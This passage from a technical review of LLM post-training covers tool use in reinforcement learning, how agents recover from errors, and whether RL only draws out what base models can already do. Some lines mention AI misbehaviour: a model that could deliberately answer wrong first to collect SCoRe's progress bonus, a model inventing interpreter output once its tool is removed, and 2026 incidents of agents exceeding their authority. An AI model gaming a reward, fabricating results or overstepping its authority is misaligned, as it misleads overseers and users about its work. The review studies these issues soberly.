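A reward for the final answer does nothing to discourage a call that makes no difference. Lin and Xu eventually found a stable way to encourage early calls, by adjusting the advantage after GRPO had calculated it. The average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME didn't improve. Early in SFT, the models that Cheng and colleagues trained repeated the same checks or went round in loops. (Repeating a call that has already failed is a separate problem of recovery.)

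Tool calls also slow training, because the processors wait while the tool runs. Li and colleagues measured 118 seconds per training step with no calls, 237 with one call allowed and 288 with two. Allowing the second call raised average accuracy by about 2 points.

Training can also make a model depend on its harness. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3 model only on examples with an interpreter and then took the interpreter away, its BeyondAIME score fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs, made up their output and reasoned from it, and 44% of its attempts ran out of tokens. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data brought the score back to 49.0% and hardly changed accuracy with the tool. The coding model that Mehta and colleagues trained improved on outside benchmarks, so dependence on a familiar setup isn't inevitable.

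### Practice that can't be repeated

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so they need to start from the same situation. If the first of eight attempts at booking a flight takes the last seat, the other seven face a different task, and their lower rewards don't mean that the model acted worse. In coding tasks, each attempt can have its own copy of the files.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at operating websites and ordinary software than at programming. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that developers need both success that is easy to check and an environment they can reset and use for many attempts in parallel. A shop like Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. He grants that copies of popular applications would solve this problem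 for computer use, though they take a lot of work to build. He sees no similar way to train models to win court cases or elections.

The successful experiments fit Patel's account. Search-R1 used a frozen copy of Wikipedia, so the same query could return the same passages every time, and each ToRL training step used 2,048 attempts. NVIDIA generated about 1.2 million attempts to train its Nemotron 3 Super model in a range of prepared environments. But this is weak evidence about the cause, because none of these developers tried the same training without the ability to reset. Patel also mentions other possible reasons for slow progress, including a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video takes up.

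There is also some evidence that the obstacle is smaller than he suggests. Mehta and colleagues improved their coding model with only eight attempts at each task, though it already had extensive training in programming. Scale's tasks show that developers can turn at least some office work into exercises that a model can practice repeatedly. But in those tasks the model reads tickets and calendars through text commands, which is easier than having to navigate a screen.

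## Recovering from failed steps and failed attempts

An agent that works through a long task with tools takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and it will get some of them wrong. Whether the attempt can still succeed depends largely on whether the agent repairs a mistake, builds on it, or repeats it.

### What a repaired error is worth

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. If it repairs no errors, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it catches and repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and it succeeds 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰).

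Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a given level s. With a success rate of p per step, the length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table applies the formula with s at 50%.

| Errors repaired | Steps without lasting damage | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
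|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| Half | 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| Nine in ten | 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

An agent could get from the top row to the bottom row either by repairing nine in ten of its errors or by making a tenth as many. Both would give the same final score, so a higher score on long tasks does not by itself show that a model has learned to recover. Repairs also take extra steps, though not many when the error rate is one in a hundred.

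The calculation assumes that errors can be repaired, but an agent can't restore a file it has overwritten without keeping a copy. It also assumes that the agent detects its errors, perhaps through an error message or a test it wrote itself. Finally, it assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened before, but experiments contradict this.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

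Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, it gets one word and adds that word's value to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

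The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from pretraining, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

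Even a small effect of this kind matters over a long task. If one uncorrected error lowers the success rate per step from 99% to 95%, the chance of completing the next 20 steps without another error drops from 82% to 36%.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. But these models also discard their reasoning from earlier turns and work out each turn afresh, and their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without thinking, so the missing history may explain the result, rather than the training. A prompt telling models to check their answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

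### Repeating the call that just failed

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the context and lets the model continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether this helps small models, using six instruction-tuned models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

The faulty call was never the models' most likely next action before the failure, but afterward the models repeated it token for token on 19% of items. When Gumaan had the models assign probabilities to four fixed candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54%.

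One explanation is that small models don't understand error messages. To test it, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without reporting whether it had worked. This splits the change in the call's log probability into two parts:

total change = effect of the call's text + effect of the news that it failed

The call's text accounted for 83% of the total, so the models were mostly copying a string in their context. Being told of the failure moved them only slightly, away from the failed code in a program-repair task and towards the failed call in a tool-use task.

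That diagnosis predicts which remedies work. Telling the model not to repeat the call made no real difference. When the harness paraphrased the failure and left out the call, exact repeats disappeared. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was worst, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the ordinary method. A model that always picks its most likely next token will do the same thing again if it sees the same context. With random sampling, a fresh start would at least produce some variety.

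These models are far smaller than the agents people use for real work, and the copying effect weakened as model size increased. Gumaan also made the failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument or making a tool's name plural. The rise from 0% therefore measures how readily a model copies a mistake placed in its context, which may differ from how readily it repeats its own.

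### Asking a model to correct itself

Researchers first tried to get models to recover from mistakes by asking them to. Several early studies reported that a model could review its answer, find the fault and improve its score. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that these gains depended on using the true answers to decide when to stop, which prevented models from changing right answers to wrong ones.

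With that help, GPT-4's score on GSM8K school mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, the score fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 questions, so its right answers fell from 191 to 178 over the two rounds. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

Gains made with the true answers as a guide can also mean little. On the multiple-choice test, this guidance raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with up to two random guesses from the other four would reach about 88%.

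Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also argued that reviews use responses that could go towards independent attempts instead. In one comparison, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers over two rounds and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine responses, the same number the debate used, scored 88.2%.

The study tested prompts on models from 2023, so its title describes only how those models responded to prompting. It did not establish whether training could produce better results.

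### Why imitating corrections fell short

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained the skill directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). After their model answers a problem, they tell it that there might be an error and ask it to correct any it finds. They give the same instruction whether or not the answer was right.

In one published example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second try it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, which made the product 24, and got the right answer, 3.

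Kumar and colleagues first tried imitation. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on cases where it had corrected its own wrong answer. In a second method, they built artificial corrections by pairing a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. For each method, they also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change right answers. The table gives the results on MATH500's competition problems. The last row shows SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they developed later.

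| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Own corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Own corrections, plus right-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial corrections, plus right-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
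| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed in two ways. In the fifth row, the second answer was never better or worse than the first, because the model had learned not to change its answers. Repeating an answer is a safe way to match the training examples, but it doesn't correct any mistakes.

The other problem, which also affects imitation of tool use, was that the examples didn't cover the model's own mistakes. As fine-tuning on artificial corrections continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first answers written by the original model, but worse at correcting its own first answers, which fine-tuning had changed.

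### SCoRe's two stages

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model always practises on its current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning, the model's first and second answers both improved, while revising helped no more than before. A model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and on the training problems this works as well as learning to correct mistakes.

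In its first stage, SCoRe rewards only the second answer and uses a strong penalty to keep the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to fix the first answer's mistakes in the second.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

total = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 3 points, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and turning a right answer into a wrong one loses 1. In theory, a model could score highest by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. There is no sign that this happened, since the first answer was right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

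Both stages contributed. The fully trained model gained 4.4 points between its first and second answers, compared with 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. A model rewarded for a single answer scored slightly higher on its first try, 61.8%, but lost 2.4 points on its second.

On mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The change between answers went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6. Of that, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. (The trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct. As a share of those, corrections rose from about one in ten to one in seven.)

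The results were different for programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short problems and tested it on another, the 164 problems in HumanEval. Before training, the model's second answers scored 3.0 points higher than its first. After training, they scored 12.2 points higher, mostly because it fixed more programs. The trained model fixed 25 programs and broke 5 without running any of them, while the original fixed 13 and broke 8.

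SCoRe also answers the objection about wasted responses. With 32 responses per mathematics problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the responses for corrections raised it by 10.5. However, the experiments covered only one round of correction, and the models were prompted to look again rather than doing so on their own. The starting models were also released Gemini models, which had already been through post-training.

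### Dead ends and planted errors

Reasoning models now reconsider their work within a single chain of thought, as in the number puzzles where they abandon one approach and try another. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR strengthens this ability beyond what imitation provides. They compared what they call distilled models, trained by SFT on worked solutions, with models that went through RLVR after that SFT.

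One test used mazes, where a dead end is easy to define and the only useful move from it is a step back. The researchers placed each model in 2,500 dead ends and recorded the probability it gave to stepping back. The average rose from 6.5% after SFT to 16.9% after RLVR for SmolLM3-3B, and from 0.7% to 15.4% for Qwen3-8B.

The low starting points may come from the SFT data. The models had imitated 30,000 solutions from a program that already had the correct route, and such solutions presumably contain few dead ends. After RLVR, Qwen3-8B had learned to back out of some dead ends fairly reliably, but it still gave the step back no measurable probability in 1,824 of the 2,500 cases.

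Saha and colleagues created something similar in mathematics by adding a step from an unrelated problem to a partial solution of an exam problem. They then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. After RLVR, accuracy rose by 5.5% for Qwen3-8B and 4.2% for Gemma 3 12B. The much larger figure for Qwen2.5-32B, 29%, is weaker evidence of what RLVR adds, because it compares two models trained differently from the same base model. All of these figures count final answers, so a model that had become better at mathematics but not at recovery would also score higher.

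RLVR also narrowed the models' choices. When Saha and colleagues sampled 128 continuations from the same point in a solution, the RLVR models produced fewer distinct ideas. This can hurt performance, as the maze results show. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of 500 mazes after SFT and 13.0% after RLVR. But when a program blocked every move into a wall, the SFT version solved 62.6% and the RLVR version only 39.2%. Much of RLVR's benefit came from avoiding illegal moves, so once a program prevented those, the SFT model's more varied routes helped more.

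### Restarting from the step that went wrong

GRPO learns little from a hard task on which nearly every attempt fails, and it penalizes the good opening of a failed attempt along with the later mistake. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, use recovery during training to address both problems. For each task the model makes four ordinary attempts, then does the following with each one:

1. It reads the attempt and the feedback, and writes a diagnosis that names the turn where things first went wrong.
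2. If the attempt could be better, it returns to that turn and continues with the diagnosis as a hint.
3. The trainer joins the original opening to the new ending and removes the hint.
4. The update ignores the shared opening and compares only the two endings.

The method also multiplies the advantage of successful attempts by up to three, so that a few successes can outweigh many failures. Separate supervised fine-tuning on diagnoses that led to better results keeps the model good at writing them.

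A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better than the original attempt on 74% of retries in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, but on only 20% in ScienceWorld, which requires longer sequences of simple experiments. The next table compares final scores with those from GRPO.

| Model and task | GRPO | R3L without retries | R3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.0% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| 1.5B, WebShop (online shopping) | 61.4% | 62.8% | 66.3% |
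| 1.5B, GSM8K | 47.4% | 56.2% | 72.1% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 93.3% | not reported | 94.8% |

Removing the retries still leaves 17 points of the 21-point gain on ALFWorld. Most of that gain evidently came from the extra weight on successes and from avoiding the instability that Shi and colleagues observed in their GRPO run. Retries mattered more on WebShop and GSM8K. The larger model gained little on ALFWorld because GRPO had already brought it to 93.3%.

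The joined attempts also limit what a model can learn about recovery, because they return to the point before the mistake and omit the mistake itself. A model trained on them learns to avoid the error. To learn to repair an error that is still in the context, with its side effects in place, the model would need examples that keep the error there. We can't tell from the final scores whether it also learned to make such repairs.

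### Agents that do not step back

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, looked for that skill in agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. Mistakes there often change a setting or overwrite a file, and the agent can't always start over on a fresh machine.

They started from runs in which an agent had completed its task, and kept only those that worked every time the same actions were replayed. They then returned to a point partway through, let the run go off course for one or five steps, and gave the agent up to ten steps to recover. They judged that the agent had restored the earlier state if replaying the rest of the original actions still completed the task correctly and the screen matched. The replay catches changes that a screenshot would miss.

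When the agents were left to continue as usual, they rarely returned to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, restored it less than 1% of the time on average. When the researchers explicitly asked for the earlier state and showed what it looked like, recovery rose by about 18 points on average across the agents. The agents therefore had some ability to recover that they rarely used during ordinary work on a task.

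The improvement was largest for three general models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B. It was much smaller for EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had extensive post-training for computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back. They found a similar difference between the two groups when they added a recovery step to full tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work.

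| Agent | Type | Without recovery step | With recovery step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Specialised | 54.9% | 51.6% |

The explanation is plausible but largely untested. It fits the maze results, where models trained on clean solutions seldom backtracked. But these agents differ in size and underlying model, and the general models have also had plenty of post-training. The general models may simply be better at following an unusual request. Each score in the table averages two runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. A direct test would measure recovery in one model before and after its computer-use training.

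The test also defines recovery strictly, as a return to the earlier state. An agent that picks the wrong font and then the right one has fixed its mistake, but the test can count this as a failure because the agent may not have returned to that state. EvoCUA-32B completes more than half of the OSWorld tasks, and it presumably fixes some of its errors without returning to an earlier state.

### How the failures of long tasks changed

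*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on recovery in longer work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do unaided, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks and had AI agents attempt each task about eight times. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons were 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and they doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

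The researchers also read a random sample of failed runs by two models, a version of GPT-4 from 2023 and the reasoning model o1.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repeating a failed action was the most common cause of failure for GPT-4 but almost vanished for o1. The drop is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size, and it suggests that o1 was much better at changing course. The rise in giving up too early is less certain. Part of it may arise because the table covers only failures, so when one cause shrinks, the others make up a larger share. The tasks o1 failed were also harder, which gave it more reason to give up.

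More persistence is not always an improvement, and it also featured in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority.

Time horizons can't show how much of an agent's success comes from recovery. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a model's horizon for 80% success would be about a third of its horizon for 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. This may be because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, or because the risk changes as a task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), horizon curves cannot identify how the risk changes within a task, but repeated runs can.

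Horizons have grown much longer since that study, and post-training has probably helped. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do at most a few additions in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, could do over 100. Part of that difference, though, comes from letting the model write out its steps.

Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in their pretraining and size. With thinking switched off, larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models kept going for many more turns in the running-total task than smaller models from the same family. The harness matters too, since Gumaan's small models stopped repeating failed calls when only the harness changed.

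The choice of tasks may also favour post-training. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program can score every task in METR's set, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and struggled most where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. An agent may never find out that it has something to fix in those conditions.

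## Evidence that the base model could already do it

Many of the gains described so far can be explained by the elicitation view, which holds that the base model already solves these problems, but rarely, and that training makes these successes common. In its strongest form, the view holds that reinforcement learning adds no new solutions and may even lose some. GRPO gives the view some support, because it can only reinforce attempts the model has already made.

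If a base model already has the abilities that post-training seems to add, it should catch up with its post-trained version when given enough attempts. A method that takes far fewer resources than post-training should also produce most of the same improvement.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RLVR-trained versions across many model families, using benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models matched or overtook them when k was large. The researchers concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the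 models could solve. They found that distillation, which is SFT on another model's solutions, could by contrast teach a model something new.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, show where the curves cross for two Qwen3 models. They trained each base model with GRPO alone on competition mathematics, then sampled 512 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

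| Attempts per problem | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 27.3% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

Both base models catch up between 128 and 256 attempts. Training can make a model less likely to solve some problems because it shifts probability towards approaches that usually work. If only an unusual approach solves a problem, and training lowers the model's success rate on that problem from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. The trained 4B model did give less varied responses. Its 16 responses to a problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

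In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

The elicitation view predicts this result, but the test was easy to pass. A problem counted as "wrong before" if the base model failed it in a single attempt, always choosing its most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, the base model solved these problems 23.5% of the time in one attempt and 78% of the time within eight attempts. Results on these school word problems therefore don't show whether training also helps with problems the base model never solves.

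### Luck, cost and the missing checker

Comparisons at large k can count lucky guesses as successes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. If the 4B base model did no better than this on the problems it couldn't really solve, its 61.6% score would mean it really solved about 50% of the problems.

Both models sometimes get the right answer by luck, so luck doesn't necessarily explain why the base model catches up. It would favour the base model only if that model's wrong answers were more varied, which they probably are, since 16 attempts gave an average of 9.4 different final answers before training and 8.0 after. The two models are practically tied at 256 attempts, so even a small advantage from luck could decide which one is ahead. But luck can't explain the results on the 29 GSM8K problems, where the success rate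 of 23.5% is far above chance.

The base model needs many attempts to catch up with the trained one, but its attempts are shorter, so comparing equal numbers of attempts overstates its relative expense. In the 4B comparison, a base attempt averaged 3,248 tokens and a trained one 6,504. The base model can therefore make 128 attempts with about as many tokens as the trained model uses for 64, and it then scores 52.5% to the trained model's 51.9%. It catches up at around 416,000 tokens per problem, which is unreasonable for a homework question but not for an open research problem. A model this small could write that much for far less than the $300 per problem that Epoch AI allows in its Erdős test.

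A more serious objection is that there may be no way to check which attempt is right. The usual method is then to take the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues report the results of these votes for each year's exam. Averaged over the four years, 16 attempts by the 4B base model included the right answer to 30.0% of the problems, but the vote picked it for only 16.7%. A single attempt by the trained model did better than the vote, with 19.3% right. The objection doesn't apply when a proof checker or a good test suite can identify a correct attempt.

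When a base model succeeds only rarely, a user has to pay for many attempts and may have no checker to pick out the correct one. This makes the rare successes less useful, but it doesn't show that the trained model's ability came from training.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If training only makes the base model's better solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes one such method, power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

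This differs from making the model favour likely tokens one at a time, because a likely token can lead to unlikely continuations. No program can list every possible response, so the sampler writes a response in blocks and repeatedly tries revisions, favouring those the base model gives a higher probability. According to Zhang and colleagues, Karan and Du came close to GRPO's results on MATH500 without any training.

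Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three base models and found a much smaller effect. On MATH500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points, while reinforcement learning added about 13 points to each model. Given eight attempts at each problem, the 4B model solved 400 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. On the AIME, power sampling was no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token.

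Long responses seem to be part of the difficulty. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that ended without an answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses fell into repetition. Every method had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the researchers tried only one main configuration, so better settings might help. But their result suggests that, on hard problems, the trained model differs from a sharpened copy of the base model, which can give high probability to wrong solutions.

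### Fixing the first two tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a much simpler intervention in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They supplied the first two tokens of a response and let the base model write the rest.

One prompt for Olmo-3-7B ends with an instruction about where to put the answer, but no full stop. The base model usually begins by adding one. If it then starts a new line, it often writes "Answer" and gives a short reply. If it leaves a blank line, it almost always continues with "Okay" and works through the problem. In 2,000 ordinary responses to MATH500 problems, the model was right 72% of the time after a blank line and 25% after a single new line.

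The model's score rose from 42% to 78% when every response began with the same two tokens, a full stop with a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. The researchers didn't need the correct answers to find this opening. They took 20 openings the model was already likely to write and chose the one whose continuations agreed most often on a final answer.

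They also had one model write the opening and the other finish the response.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |

On this test, the fixed opening accounts for practically all of the benefit of training. Longer responses alone don't explain the gain, because some other openings made responses even longer but lowered the score. Even without the opening, the base model solved 94.0% of the problems when it had 16 attempts, compared with 95.4% with the opening.

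### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

The word "okay" has no mathematical content, so Wang and colleagues looked in the training data for the source of its effect. The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced every "okay" with "chicken" in a mid-training mix of 10 billion tokens, then trained a model on the modified mix.

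When forced to begin with a blank line and "Chicken", the model trained on the edited text scored 37.2% on MATH500. A model trained on the unedited mix scored 2.4% with the same opening. In one example, the model trained on the edited text solved a factorisation problem, while the other model responded to it by inventing a question about chicken nuggets. In other contexts, "chicken" still meant a bird or food.

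A similar edit replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". The score with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" was 6% before the edit and 17% after it, about the same as the 15% for "Think step by step".

These experiments show that a base model can have an ability whose use depends on an arbitrary cue. They also show that some of this ability, or at least the means of eliciting it, comes from reasoning examples that developers put into mid-training. Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training, so under his definition the result is partly evidence of what post-training adds. But mid-training can't explain the whole effect, because the original "Okay" opening already improved accuracy before that stage.

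The method also doesn't work on every base model. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which never scored above 2% without worked examples in the prompt. This fits the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, in which a smaller Llama model needed brief training on search habits before reinforcement learning could improve it much.

### Borrowing one token in 25

At each token of the response, Zhang and colleagues' program gives the base model and the trained model the same text and compares their most likely next tokens. If the tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program inserts the trained model's choice. Both models then continue from the resulting text.

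With the 4B models, the program borrowed about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average response. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on the 120 AIME problems and how much of the improvement from training each method recovers.

| Method | AIME score | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| As above, plus the base model's own top choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
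| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The 90.5% has a wide confidence interval, from 77% to 109%. The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", so every response with borrowed tokens does too. The later borrowed tokens add another 5.2 points.

In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. Opening and pause words such as "Wait", together with the prefix "Re", made up only 2.6%.

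Some of the pauses were still useful. In one response, the model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and a borrowed "Wait" led it to check for double counting. But when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule, inserting "Wait" whenever the base model had just written a formula and was about to write a section heading, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Combining that kind of rule with the "Alright" opening reduced it to 0.26%. A pause seems to help when there is something to check, and a simple rule can't identify when that is.

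### Why the two studies disagree about the opening

The opening improves results as much as training does in one study and about a third as much in the other. The next table compares several results from the two studies. The last column is the improvement from the opening divided by the improvement from training.

| Study and model | Test | Base | With opening | Trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
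| Wang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B | MATH500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Wang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 54.9% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 81% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 35% |

Difficulty explains part of the disagreement. With Olmo-3-7B, the opening of the solution accounts for all of the training gain on MATH500 but only about half on the 2024 AIME. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt recovered 97% of the training gain on GSM8K but 36% on MATH500, which is harder. A good start may be enough for a problem that needs a few routine steps, while a longer solution has more places to go wrong.

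Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the opening beats training for Qwen3-14B on the AIME. The strength of the training also matters, because a more effective run produces a larger gain for the opening to account for. Wang and colleagues trained that model themselves for 300 steps on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with at most 4,096 tokens per attempt. Both studies also trained the same Qwen3-4B base model, which after training scored 75.4% on MATH500 in one study and 84.4% in the other.

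The baseline scores also differed. Without a fixed opening, the base version of Qwen3-4B scored 54.9% on MATH500 in one study and 71.1% in the other, which used a different prompt. That second prompt may already have produced some of the improvement that a fixed opening could give. Wang and colleagues also searched for a good opening for each model and prompt, while Zhang and colleagues used the word their trained model was most likely to start with.

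The effect of the token limits is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues allowed 31,744 tokens per response, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192. A tight limit could hurt a base model that has just begun to reason at length, but it would also hurt the trained model, whose responses averaged 6,504 tokens. On MATH500, the Olmo opening helped at every budget from 1,000 tokens up. Nobody has repeated the AIME test on the same pair of Qwen3-4B models under both limits.

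The two studies also seem to disagree about where in a response training changes a model's predictions, but they can both be right. Wang and colleagues found that the base and trained models' predictions differ most at the first two tokens and only slightly afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found useful differences throughout the response. The average difference over 6,000 tokens can be small even if the models disagree at 250 of them.

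### Do borrowed tokens show what the base model can do?

In the borrowing experiment, the base model wrote 96% of the text, but the trained model chose the other 4% after reading the problem and everything written so far. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the base model had the ability all along.

Those choices can contain enough information to specify the answer. Picking one answer from 0 to 999 takes about ten bits, and the 250 borrowed tokens would supply that if only one in 25 settled an even choice between two options. About five borrowed tokens in each of the 38 successful responses were numbers. Nothing suggests that the trained model was simply passing on answers, and its own answers were usually wrong. But the experiment can't separate the base model's reasoning from the trained model's guidance.

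A fixed opening is much cleaner evidence. It is the same for every problem, so it contains nothing about any particular answer, and the base model has to do all the mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring how short a program can raise a model's score, and a two-token opening is a very short program. By contrast, running the trained model was the only method that worked in this study for choosing the borrowed tokens.

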